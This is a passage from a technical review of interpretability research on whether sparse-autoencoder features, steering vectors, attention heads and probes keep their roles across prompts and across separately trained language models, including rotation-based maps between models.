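- SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. Principal component analysis, which looks for the directions of greatest variance, gave at most 15%.
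- Recovery of both broad and narrow features was best in the two largest sizes. Some broad features disappeared at medium sizes and then returned, although the dip vanished when the smaller SAEs could use more features at once.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who required the encoder and decoder to agree and changed only the random seed. Embeddings are also a model's final output, whereas a lifted component has to work with activations partway through the computation. Still, the results suggest that at least the common SAE features are stable rather than accidents of training.

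All these comparisons are within a single network. If a second network had the same $z(x)$ but different directions $A'$, its features would fire on the same inputs as the first network's, but the cosines between the two networks' decoder directions would look random. The theory does not guarantee that the second network has the same $z(x)$.

### A random rotation between training runs

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) proposes that separately trained transformers of the same architecture compute the same function in randomly rotated coordinates. The study used a toy transformer with 104,448 parameters and a 64-dimensional stream, trained on sequences of three kinds of bracket. At each position, it had to output the bracket's type, how many brackets were still open, and whether the sequence was valid so far. The study also used nine versions of Pythia-70m, a language model with a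 512-dimensional stream, each trained from a different random seed.

When McCann applied an SAE trained on one Pythia seed to another seed's activations, the average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 and was negative through most of the network. A single Procrustes rotation, fitted on one batch of activations, raised it to between 0.85 and 0.99. In the toy model, rotation raised it to between 0.976 and 0.990, within 0.025 of the SAE's score on its own network.

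Four of the five main toy networks used frozen copies of the first one's input and output weights, which might have made them unusually alike. But McCann also trained five toy networks that shared no weights, and rotation raised their scores from below −0.5 to at least 0.965.

The fitted rotations looked random. For a rotation $R$ in $d$ dimensions, $\|R - I\|^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)$. A random rotation has a trace near zero, so its distance from the identity should be about $\sqrt{2 \times 512} = 32$. The fitted Pythia rotations averaged 31.99, and their eigenvalues were also spread like those of random rotations. The best reordering of coordinates was only about 7% closer to $R$ than no reordering, which is what chance would produce, so relabelling coordinates, as Sweeney did for copies of one model, would not be enough here.

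High explained variance is weaker evidence for shared features than it seems. McCann also ran the toy model's SAE on random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and the explained variance was 0.94 to 0.98. McCann uses this result to show how badly the unrotated transfer fails. But the noise has none of the sparse structure that an SAE is meant to find, so a high score doesn't require matching features. Much of the recovery could come from aligning the directions in which the activations vary most.

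The firing patterns are a better guide. McCann passed both networks' activations through the same SAE and correlated each feature's strength across tokens. In Pythia, the average correlation was below 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. Depending on the layer, 15% to 51% of features then had a correlation above 0.5. Rotation clearly helps, but in most layers many features still fire on substantially different tokens. The instability that Paulo and Belrose found can't explain these differences, because this test used only one SAE.

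The toy networks' weights matched even less well. McCann searched for the reordering, rescaling and rotation that would bring two networks' weights closest together, and the remaining error was about 280 times the preset threshold. The effects of removing each of ten components correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 between networks. Two networks can therefore have similar activations, up to a rotation, but divide the computation differently among their components. This suggests that grade 4 transfer is less likely to work, because it requires moving the components themselves.

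### Where the decoder cosine of 0.9 comes from

McCann also reports that when a separate SAE was trained on each network, the decoder directions matched closely without any rotation. The average best cosine was 0.89 in the toy model and 0.91 to 0.93 in Pythia. At least 98% of features in the toy model's late layers and 99% in Pythia's intermediate layers scored above 0.5. McCann's explanation is that the decoders agree while the encoders read from rotated coordinates.

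This is hard to accept. An SAE's encoder and decoder both work in the coordinates of the residual stream, so rotating the stream should rotate both. If the Pythia rotations are as random as they look, the best raw cosine similarities should be near 0.16. Paulo and Belrose also found far less agreement between dictionaries trained on the *same* network.

A shared initialisation could explain the figure. If every SAE began with the same random decoder and training moved its columns only a little, the columns would match across SAEs regardless of what the networks had learned. This is only a suspicion, because McCann does not state how the SAEs were initialised. However, Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. They think this probably explains another group's success in matching features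 between neighbouring layers. Aligning the activations before training the SAEs would also produce high cosines, though McCann describes no such step.

This would be easy to check by retraining the SAEs from different seeds and measuring how far each column moves from its starting point. Until someone does, the 0.9 shouldn't count as evidence that the networks share features. The reconstruction results don't depend on that figure, since they use one SAE and two sets of activations.

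McCann presents decoder cosine as the field's standard evidence for universality. However, *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work as pairing features across models by correlated activations, and Bricken and colleagues also used that measure. A problem with raw decoder cosines would not affect results based on correlated activations.

### Steering without the rotation

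McCann then built steering vectors in one network and added them to others without rotating them. In the toy networks with frozen output weights, a vector for bracket depth transferred cleanly because the shared weights fixed its direction. A vector that suppressed the "invalid" signal needed about four times the strength. A third vector, for closing brackets, had a much larger effect in the other networks than in its own. At low strength, it had no effect in its own network but cut accuracy by 18 percentage points in the others.

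In Pythia, McCann tested vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers. All three changed the other networks' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original's. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, and *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann's summary on the forum LessWrong, describes the vectors as steering the opposite way. The Pythia measurements don't establish that, because they use KL divergence, which measures how much the output probabilities change but not in which direction. A vector that scrambled the output would also score high.

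A random rotation wouldn't be expected to cause a reversal either, because it would leave the vector nearly at right angles to the host's corresponding direction. The obvious remedy is to rotate the vector before adding it, but McCann reports no test of this, and the LessWrong summary lists the resulting improvement as a prediction.

### Networks with a common ancestor

Many pairs of networks share some of their training. A chat model, for example, is usually a base model with further training, so the two begin with the same coordinates and features. But judging by McCann's data, coordinates can drift within a single run. Between an early and a final checkpoint of one Pythia model, the fitted rotation was about half as far from the identity as between separate runs. This comparison covered only one layer of one model, and most of the training took place between the two checkpoints.

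In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuning more systematically. They trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths each, and applied the SAEs unchanged to the matching chat models. Switching from web text to chat text raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, while switching from the base to the chat model added only 2–3%.

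One possible reason is that fine-tuning barely changes the activations. To test this, Galichin and colleagues looked at the 13% to 17% of tokens where the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. On these tokens, the SAE's squared error in reconstructing the chat activation was 30% to 70% of the squared distance between the two activations, so the SAE was capturing something specific to the chat model.

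Galichin and colleagues also compared which features were active in the base and chat models, dividing the number active in both by the number active in either. If the base model used features A, B, C and D and the chat model used C, D, E and F, the ratio would be 2/6, or 0.33. The measured ratios ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. They call this feature drift, meaning that the directions remain useful but fine-tuning changes when the features are active. In one case study, features that became active on harmful requests only after fine-tuning helped control whether the chat model refused.

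This method can miss new features because a base model's SAE can describe a chat model only in terms of the base model's features. A new feature would show up as reconstruction error or as an odd mixture of old ones. SAEs trained directly on the chat models did about 9% better, even though they were trained on a quarter as many tokens, so the chat models may have some new features. But if drift is the main effect, a feature's direction may survive fine-tuning while its label becomes inaccurate. Someone who lifts a feature from a base model into its chat version would need to check what it responds to there.

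How far fine-tuning moves the coordinates seems to vary. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that a language model's activations stayed closely aligned throughout fine-tuning. But *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, changed the basis of the representation as well as the feature strengths. A common ancestor makes a direct lift more plausible but doesn't guarantee that it will work.

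### One dictionary for several networks

Ognev and colleagues trained one dictionary on four base models from different families, rather than training separate dictionaries and matching them afterwards. The models have about a billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. They use different tokenizers, so the method first finds stretches of text whose ends line up with token boundaries in all four.

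Each model has its own encoder, decoder and feature directions, but all four use the same feature numbering. If feature 512 stands for French in one model, it should stand for French in the others. By default, each training step adds up every feature's normalised strengths across the models and activates the features with the highest totals. A random half of the steps use only one model's strengths to select features, so that the SAE also works when only one model is present. Each decoder is trained to rebuild its own model's activations, both from that model's feature strengths and from those of the other models.

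When features were selected separately for each model, the shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs. Correlations in feature strength between models were also 1.8 times as high as for separate SAEs matched afterwards. Descriptions of the shared features were about as accurate as those for separate SAEs, at least among features with clear descriptions.

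Comparing separate SAEs may have underestimated how much the networks have in common, since some of the differences come from the SAEs themselves. But the new training objective directly rewards agreement, so the new figures may be too high. Ognev and colleagues claim only that a shared dictionary can be learned for the models they tested.

Their test with new models is more demanding. They froze the dictionary, trained only a new model's encoder, decoder and biases, and got reconstruction almost as good as a dedicated SAE's. But training still fitted these parts to the existing features. Attaching an untrained network in the same way, as Bansal and colleagues did with stitching, would help show how much agreement the encoder and decoder can produce by themselves.

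Other work supports this. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) trains a single SAE in a common space that several models map into. The shared SAE keeps 93.8% to 98.8% of the usefulness of separate SAEs, measured by how well the models still predict text. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives each model a private set of features alongside the shared ones, which is sensible because a dictionary with only shared features has no natural place for something that only one model has learned.

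### Are neurons the better unit?

All this work assumes that a second network has to extract the features worth comparing. Cammarata disagrees in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026. The essay argues that researchers should study the network's own neurons instead, and that the field gave up on them because it misread the early evidence for superposition.

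Cammarata now thinks that a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars detects a V shape. Researchers had taken it as an example of unrelated concepts packed into one neuron. Other neurons seem to acquire related meanings over time, which Cammarata calls recursive generalization. For example, a language-model neuron that first detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

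In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Bricken and colleagues had found the typical neuron in their small one-layer model impossible to interpret.

Critics mostly dispute how much this changes. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said the work is interesting but doesn't greatly change the overall picture, and that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. The blog thezvi criticized comparing the 90% with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI could interpret, since the models and methods differ. In a closer comparison, Cammarata now finds one main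 meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Nanda also worries that understanding part of what a neuron does won't guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron may play a different role in combination with others.

If Cammarata is right, comparing networks becomes simpler in one respect, because a trained network's neurons are fixed and don't depend on an SAE's random seed. Their order and scale are still arbitrary, but correlating activations accounts for both.

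However, a feature can be easy to interpret without recurring in other networks. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that smaller ones had coarser neurons. Where a small network had one neuron for cars, a larger one had several for different kinds of car. The neurons in both networks are interpretable, but the small network has none that matches the large one's sports-car detector. A neuron moved from either network into another would also still have input and output weights that use its original network's coordinates.

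## Does a component keep its role on another prompt in the same model?

Moving a component's activation between two prompts in the same model avoids most of the obstacles described so far. Both prompts run through the same weights, so the coordinates and scale already match, and all the later layers that normally use the component are present. If the activation still doesn't play the same role on the second prompt, a better rotation won't make it do so in another network.

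This test moves activations, not weights. If a head that copies names outputs "Mary" on one prompt, patching that output into another prompt transfers "Mary" but not the ability to copy names. A failure is therefore direct evidence against grade 3 lifts but only indirect evidence against grade 4 lifts. This distinction also matters for a study discussed later, which patches 17 attention heads between models.

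### Four kinds of evidence for a role

Researchers often assign a role to a component after removing, reading and restoring it. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) treats these as separate kinds of evidence and adds a fourth by moving the component's activation to a new prompt.

Removing a component means setting its output to zero and measuring how much the behaviour suffers. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports that removing nine SAE features cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%. As a control, removing nine other features with similar frequency and strength left accuracy at 93.6% on average. Such damage shows that the behaviour depends on the component, but the component may serve other behaviours too. In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues removed the heads that retrieved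 facts for one of eight tasks based on company filings, and accuracy often fell on the other tasks as well.

Decoding means reading the relevant information from the component's activation with a probe, which can succeed even where the model never uses that information.

Restoring means putting the component's original activation back after removing it, on the same prompt. If removal lowers a score by 2 points and restoring the activation reduces the loss to 0.5 points, restoration recovers 75% of the lost score. Restoring the activation only at the prompt's tokens or only at the answer's tokens shows when the component matters. But the restored activation contains everything the component computed on that prompt, so even a full recovery doesn't show which part of the activation mattered.

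For the fourth kind, the researcher takes the activation from a source prompt, such as "What is 8 + 2?", and patches it into a target prompt, such as "What is 8 − 2?". If the activation represents addition, the model should answer 10.

### Function vectors

The best-known success of this kind is the function vector, which Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted from several models, including the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They gave each model prompts containing examples of a task, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", and recorded what every attention head added to the residual stream at the last token. For each head $h$ and task $t$, they averaged this output over the task's prompts $P_t$, and then summed the averages over a small set of heads $A$:

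$$\bar a_h^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_h(p), \qquad v_t = \sum_{h \in A} \bar a_h^{\,t}$$

Averaging keeps what the antonym prompts have in common and dilutes anything specific to "clean". To choose the heads, Todd and colleagues shuffled the answers in the prompts so the examples no longer demonstrated a task. They then replaced each head's output in turn with its average and measured how much more likely the correct answer became. They built the vector from the ten most effective of GPT-J's 448 heads.

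Adding $v_t$ to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers, raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% when the model received a word without any examples. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. The tests included only words that the model handled correctly when given ten examples, so the scores measure how well the vector triggers an ability the model already has. Adding the average of GPT-J's whole residual stream, instead of the vector built from selected heads, raised accuracy to only 9.5%.

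The function vectors had much less effect when added in late layers. Todd and colleagues infer that a function vector triggers a procedure that later layers carry out. An antonym vector would therefore work in another network only if that network had its own procedure for finding antonyms. A single vector may also not be enough for harder tasks. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) gives the example of bijections, where the model has to map pairs in both directions.

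Function vectors also carry the format of the prompts they came from. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted vectors for seven relations, including antonyms, from open-ended and multiple-choice questions. In the four models they tested, the two formats gave nearly perpendicular vectors for the same relation. They then tried to steer the model back to antonyms on prompts with three antonym examples followed by two English–French translations. For the word "salty", an antonym vector from open-ended English prompts made Llama 3.1 70B 56 percentage points more likely to answer "sweet". An antonym vector from French prompts made French words more likely instead, and one from multiple-choice prompts mostly made an opening bracket more likely.

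Opiełka and colleagues also built vectors from the heads whose outputs for a relation were most similar across formats. These vectors raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points whichever format they came from, but had little effect unless the prompt already contained examples of the relation. In every model, at most 4 of the top 20 heads chosen this way were also among the top 20 for function vectors. So the heads that represent a relation most consistently are mostly not the ones that make the model apply it. Someone choosing heads to lift by how well their activations match across prompts or networks could easily pick the wrong ones.

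### Attention heads under stricter controls

Quirke tested whether individual heads, or sets of up to five, could switch a model from one computation to another. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. There were five families of 25 questions each: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties such as odd or even, dates, and clock times. About 8 of the 15 combinations of model and family received the full transfer test.

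With factual recall added as a sixth family, removing the best five heads clearly damaged one family more than the others in 13 of 18 combinations. Probes on these heads identified the family with 76% to 93% accuracy. Probes on random heads from the same layers did at least as well, so probe accuracy could not be used to identify the heads that mattered.

The transfer test needs controls. If patching a head from "8 + 2" into "8 − 2" makes 10 more likely, the head may have carried addition, but it may also have carried the number 10 or general information about the source prompt.

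- The same-answer control uses two prompts with different operations and the same answer, such as "4 + 2" and "8 − 2". An addition signal should still push the target toward 10. If the patch instead favours 6 as strongly as the original patch favoured 10, it is carrying the answer.
- The matched-context control, which Quirke calls the same-computation control, uses two prompts with the same operation, such as "9 − 5" and "8 − 2". There is no operation to switch. If the patch makes 4 more likely by as much as the original patch did for 10, it is carrying over the source prompt in general.

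Quirke also required the patch to change which answer the model ranked first, because a small shift in probability only shows that the patch had some effect.

No head or set of heads passed. The table lists the eight cases in which restoring the activation at the prompt's tokens had repaired most of the damage. A repair above 100% means the score ended slightly higher than before the removal.

| Model and family | Heads | Damage repaired | Change in log-probability of the source's answer | Result |
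|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | Top head | 82% | +1.209 | Control rose more |
| Llama, digit properties | Third head | 100% | +0.001 | No effect |
| Llama, comparison | Second head | 95% | −0.210 | Wrong direction |
| Llama, comparison | Third head | 104% | −0.015 | Almost no effect |
| Mistral, dates | Top head | 102% | +0.001 | No effect |
| Mistral, dates | Top five | 98% | −0.006 | No effect |
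| Mistral, comparison | Top head | 95% | +0.126 | Controls moved similarly |
| Mistral, comparison | Top five | 83% | +0.088 | Controls moved similarly |

The Qwen result on clock times shows why the controls matter. Removing the top five heads divided the probability of the correct answer by about 6.5, compared with at most 1.6 for the other families. Patching the leading head from a time-addition prompt into a time-subtraction prompt made the source's answer about 3.4 times as likely, but the matched-context control made it 3.8 times as likely, so the increase does not show that the head transferred addition. Other candidate answers also became more likely, including impossible ones. The head is in the first layer, where it can read only the token embeddings, so it may have carried over information about the source prompt's words.

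### Could the test have detected a transfer?

A negative result is informative only if the method could have given a positive one, so Quirke tested a function vector for comparison tasks in Qwen. The vector raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80% on prompts that left the task open. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison, the success rate was 0% with or without the vector.

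A vector can change the answer to an open prompt more easily because no answer has much support yet. Suppose a model gives a word's definition a score of 1 and its antonym a score of 0. Adding 2 to the antonym's score will change the answer. If the prompt requests the definition and raises its score to 6, the same vector still brings the antonym only to 2, so the answer stays the same. Later heads can also attend to the instruction again after the patch, since it remains in the prompt. Many studies use the easier setting. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026), for example, takes each function vector from a single prompt but still tests it on uninformative prompts.

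Quirke's second positive control was a two-layer transformer trained to add and subtract, keeping only the last digit. All three training runs learned the task perfectly, but only one developed a compact signal for the operation in its residual stream, so the other two couldn't show whether the method works. In the run with the signal, adding it raised the rate of successful switches from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the strongest random vector of equal size.

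Neither control shows that the method would detect an operation carried by an attention head in a real model against an explicit instruction, so Quirke doesn't claim that such heads are absent. The tests also left out MLP layers, and the main head results have no confidence intervals. A follow-up experiment looked for a direction in Qwen's stream that separates addition from subtraction inside expressions such as $(a \pm b) \times c$. A probe could read the operation easily, but adding the direction switched none of 32 answers either way, which puts the true switching rate below about 11% with 95% confidence. For one of the two switches, the vector barely changed the output, so that half of the result is weaker.

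Larger patches can override the task set by the prompt. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) gave a model examples of one task, then replaced the whole residual stream at the last token of a middle layer with the stream from another task. In three pairs of tasks, the model performed the inserted task with 77%, 78% and 95% accuracy. *Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2023) used a similar patch to make models answer one prompt's question about another prompt's story. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, the correct answer kept at least 70% of its usual probability.

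A request can therefore move between prompts, at least when the patch includes everything earlier layers have written at that position. Single heads may fail because each holds only part of the request, much as Bushnaq and colleagues found a previous-token function spread over several heads. But function vectors, which come from a few selected heads, can sometimes overcome a competing prompt too. When Todd and colleagues added their antonym vector to the sentence "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J's rate of producing antonyms rose from 2.4% to 52.7%.

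### Modules of co-activating features

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for larger units by grouping SAE features that activate together. They ran Gemma 2 2B on prompts such as "The capital city of China is", preceded by three examples. In each layer, they kept the features that were among the five strongest at any token. They then linked features in neighbouring layers if their strengths across the prompt correlated above 0.9, and discarded features that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text. The remaining connected groups are the candidate modules.

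The researchers removed each module in turn to see which ones affected the answer, then chose by hand those that stood for a country, a word or a relation such as "capital city". For countries, they kept only the features that recurred across questions about the capital, currency and language. Removing the China module when the model was asked for China's capital replaced "Beijing" with other capitals, led by Madrid.

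Researchers steered the model by removing modules that matched the question and amplifying others. They tested this on prompts with new wording and no examples. When the question was about China's currency, removing the China and currency modules and amplifying the Nigeria and language modules made the model answer "English" with 96% probability.

| Task | Switch the country or word | Switch the relation | Switch both |
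|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about 10 countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating 11 words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming 8 verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For country facts, using only the most influential feature from each module lowered the success rates to 83%, 83% and 75%, so the group has more effect than its strongest member. Gemma 2 9B gave similar results to the smaller model on this task. The country modules were fairly specific, since removing those for one country fact left accuracy on the others at 100%. The verb modules were much less specific, and removing them cut accuracy on country facts to 73%. Switching to synonyms, antonyms or the past tense never worked. Function vectors handle antonyms fairly well, so looking for features that co-activate across layers may be a poor way to find some relations.

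These modules meet part of Quirke's standard. They pass the removal test, and they change the model's top answer on a differently worded prompt, which Quirke's heads failed to do. Deng, Hu and colleagues did not use same-answer controls, but their country task provides some of the same evidence. A single Nigeria module leads to "Abuja", "Naira" or "English" depending on the question, so it can't just be carrying one answer. This argument doesn't apply to the verbs, because the researchers used separate modules for each combination of verb and transformation.

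The steering test is easier than Quirke's in one respect, because removing the China module before amplifying the Nigeria module weakens the competing information and makes the prompt more like an open one. Amplifying the Nigeria module alone would show whether it can override China. Amplifying random groups of features, matched for size and frequency, would show how much of the effect depends on choosing the right features. The researchers also set the feature strengths themselves, so the test shows that the directions work on a new prompt, but not that a copied activation would work.

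Lifting the China module into another model would be more complicated than lifting a single steering vector. The module's features span nearly all of Gemma's layers, so each would need a matching direction at a suitable depth in the host. The host would also need to have already learned China's capital and currency.

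## Carrying features and directions between models with a fitted map

Patching between two prompts in one model needs no translation, but separately trained models may represent the same concept along unrelated directions, as the near-random rotations between McCann's Pythia runs suggest. Researchers therefore use a fitted map to translate a feature, probe or steering vector from one model to the other. Experiments with these maps give the strongest positive evidence for lifting, but they reach only grade 2 or 3, not grade 4, because the host's own layers still do the computing.

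### Fitting and using the map

The researcher first runs the same text through both models and pairs their activations token by token. If the models split the text into tokens differently, the researcher can instead pair activations at positions both models share, such as the last token of a sentence or name.

The next step is to choose which layers to pair. Many studies match relative depth, so that layer 12 of 24 goes with layer 16 of 32. Chen and colleagues instead fixed a layer in the smaller model and picked the layer in the larger model whose activations correlated best with those of the fixed layer. Both rules assume that each layer has a single counterpart. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) drops that assumption and finds that each target layer corresponds to a band of neighbouring source layers, with the order of layers roughly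 preserved. A one-to-one pairing therefore probably loses some information.

Researchers then fit the map. They often use ridge regression to fit an affine map, $x_H \approx Wx_D + b$, with a penalty on large entries of $W$. To fit a rotation instead, they use the Procrustes formula. If the two streams differ in width, the formula gives a rectangular map that preserves lengths and angles within a shared subspace and drops everything outside it. The studies below also call this rectangular map a rotation.

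How to translate an object depends on what it is. An activation becomes $Wx_D + b$. A steering vector $d$ is a difference between activations, so the offset cancels and it becomes $Wd$. A probe has to go the other way. It scores a donor activation as $r \cdot x_D$, but in the host only $x_H$ is available, so one needs a second map that takes host activations back, $x_D \approx Bx_H + c$. Then

$$r \cdot (Bx_H) = (B^\top r)\cdot x_H$$

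and the probe's vector in the host is $B^\top r$. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, call these the steering law and the probe law. For example, suppose the host stores the donor's first coordinate at double size, so $(x, y)$ becomes $(2x, y)$. The steering vector $(1, 1)$ becomes $(2, 1)$. A probe that adds the two coordinates has to halve the first one, so it becomes $(0.5, 1)$. With a pure rotation, the two laws give the same vector. An SAE feature needs both laws, because its encoder row reads the stream and its decoder column writes to it.

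The last step is to test the translated feature or direction on data not used to fit the map. The host model's own direction for the same concept serves as a ceiling for performance, and a random direction or a scrambled map as a floor.

### Moving an autoencoder, a probe and a steering vector

Chen and colleagues worked with three pairs of models, each from a single family: Pythia 70M and 160M, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each pair, they trained affine maps in both directions at once on ordinary web text, penalizing them whenever sending an activation to the other model and back changed it.

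One experiment tested how much information the mapping preserves by inserting a mapped activation partway through the other model and letting that model finish predicting the text. Mapping from GPT-2 small to medium gave a prediction loss of 3.08 (lower is better), compared with 3.07 for GPT-2 small alone and 2.77 for GPT-2 medium alone. The larger model's upper layers therefore predicted no better from the small model's activations than the small model itself did. Mapping from Gemma 2 2B to 9B gave a loss of 3.28, worse than either model alone.

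They then moved whole SAEs into the larger models. Without further training, the moved SAEs left 39% to 52% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11% to 21% in their original models. That is a partial success at grade 2. One cause is that an SAE from a narrow stream can read and write only a subspace of a wider one. For the Gemma pair, that subspace covers 2,304 of 3,584 dimensions.

The moved weights were more useful as a starting point for training. On Pythia 160M, an SAE initialized with them reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than one initialized randomly. Fitting the map took about 1% as much computation as a full SAE training run. But this saving assumes that the small model's SAE already exists. Training it takes about two-thirds as much computation as training the larger one, so someone who wants only the larger SAE would save nothing. The advantage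 also seems to shrink with further training. In Chen and colleagues' rough fits, error fell more slowly with added computation when training started from the moved weights than when it started from random ones.

A probe trained on the stream of Pythia 70M did about as well on Pythia 160M's mapped activations as a probe trained on Pythia 160M itself, averaged over eight classification datasets. This is a clear grade 2 result. Probes that relied on a handful of SAE features lost more accuracy, especially on datasets about code and languages, but nearly caught up after being retrained on the same features. So the moved features still contained the information, but the old probe no longer combined them correctly.

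The steering experiment is close to the French example. For each of 20 European languages, Chen and colleagues subtracted the average activation on English text from the average on the other language, using 100 pairs of sentences. They mapped the resulting vector into the other Gemma model, the host, and scaled it to the strength typical of that language in the host. This is a legitimate way to set the strength, though it requires some host activations in the language. They then gave the host 163 prompts that did not ask for any particular language and counted the replies in the target language. Without steering, at most 1% of replies were in the target language.

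| Target language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For French and German this is a grade 3 lift. But when the 2B model was the host, the moved vectors recovered more than 80% of the effect for only six of the 20 languages, and less than 30% for eleven. Recovery tended to be higher for languages that are common in the web text. Mostly English text provides little data for mapping the directions that matter for Latvian, so an obvious next step is to fit the map on multilingual text.

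In the 9B model, the moved French vector scored 69% and the model's own French vector scored only 9%, probably because of a problem with the baseline. The nine languages from French to Romanian, in alphabetical order of their codes, all scored 9% or less with the 9B model's own vectors, although the 2B model's own vectors scored 23% to 83% on them. Because the nine are consecutive in the list, the low scores suggest a problem with the experiment, not with those languages. The moved vector's 69% is still a real effect, but it doesn't show that a moved vector can outperform the model's own.

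Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they computed these vectors at the end of chat prompts, next to special formatting tokens that never occur in the web text.

### Which features move well

Chen and colleagues compared each feature with its moved copy by scoring both at every token and correlating the scores. The score is the feature's strength multiplied by how much its direction promotes the token that actually comes next. This is stricter than correlating strengths alone because it accounts for the feature's direct effect on the output as well as when it fires.

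They also classified features as structural or semantic by having a language model rewrite each test sentence several times, keeping the structure and changing the meaning. A list of fruits might become a list of animals, for example. A feature that fires on the last comma of a list fires on every version and counts as structural, while a fruit feature fires only on some versions and counts as semantic.

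In GPT-2, structural features moved fairly consistently, while semantic features either moved very well or hardly moved at all. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions for more specific meanings but handle basic sentence structure much as smaller ones do. That would fit Cammarata's finding that larger image networks have more specific neurons. But the classification is noisy, and the scores are correlations, so they don't show that a moved feature changes what the host model does.

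Two SAE features in GPT-2 small are entropy features, which affect the model's confidence more than its choice of token. They work by writing large vectors along directions that the output matrix maps close to zero, and they kept both properties when moved to GPT-2 medium. Another feature deactivates an attention head by making it attend to the opening token of the text, where the head has little effect. In GPT-2 medium, deleting the moved feature's contribution to one head reduced that head's attention to the opening token, just as in the original model. This causal effect in the host comes close to grade 3, although the test measured attention and not output. Oddly, the same feature also did the opposite in GPT-2 medium, activating attention instead of deactivating it.

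### Swapping in another model's "France"

The two models in each of Chen and colleagues' pairs came from the same family and used the same tokenizer. *Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, tested 12 base models from eight families, with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters.

Their experiment relies on a common account of how language models recall facts, in which the early and middle layers build a representation of the subject at its last token, and later layers use it as a key to look up the answer. The host receives a prompt such as "The capital of Germany is", which it would normally complete with "Berlin". The researchers replace the host's activation at "Germany" with the donor's translated activation at "France". If the host now outputs "Paris", its later layers have used the donor's key.

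The map is a rotation with a single scale factor:

$$\hat z_H = \mu_H + s\,R\,(z_D - \mu_D), \qquad s = \frac{\|Z_H\|}{\|Z_D\|}$$

Here $\mu_D$ and $\mu_H$ are the average keys in the two models, $Z_D$ and $Z_H$ are matrices of keys with the averages subtracted, and $R$ is the Procrustes rotation. The data covered 8,800 facts of 16 kinds, such as capitals and authors. For each pair of models, Cheng and colleagues kept only the facts that both recall. They fitted the map on fewer than 5,000 of these, used a second set to choose the layers, and tested on subjects that appeared in neither set.

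Across 20 pairs of models, the median success rate was 41%, ranging from 34% to 46%. Random and shuffled rotations never succeeded more than 2.2% of the time. The host's own "France" activation, taken from a different prompt, succeeded 55% of the time, so the donor's activations worked about three-quarters as often as the host's own. Even the host's own activation often fails, probably because the tokens after "Germany" have already picked up information about it in earlier layers.

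More flexible maps rarely helped. Ridge regression was significantly better than the rotation for one pair and significantly worse for eleven, and a small trained neural network had the same record. Much of the flexible maps' trouble seems to be about size. A regression that cannot predict the host's activations exactly plays safe by predicting values too close to the average, which makes for a weak key. When the researchers rescaled the ridge map's output, it was better for four pairs and worse for only three. The rotation suffered from the same problem when they gave it the scale that minimises squared error. That scale is

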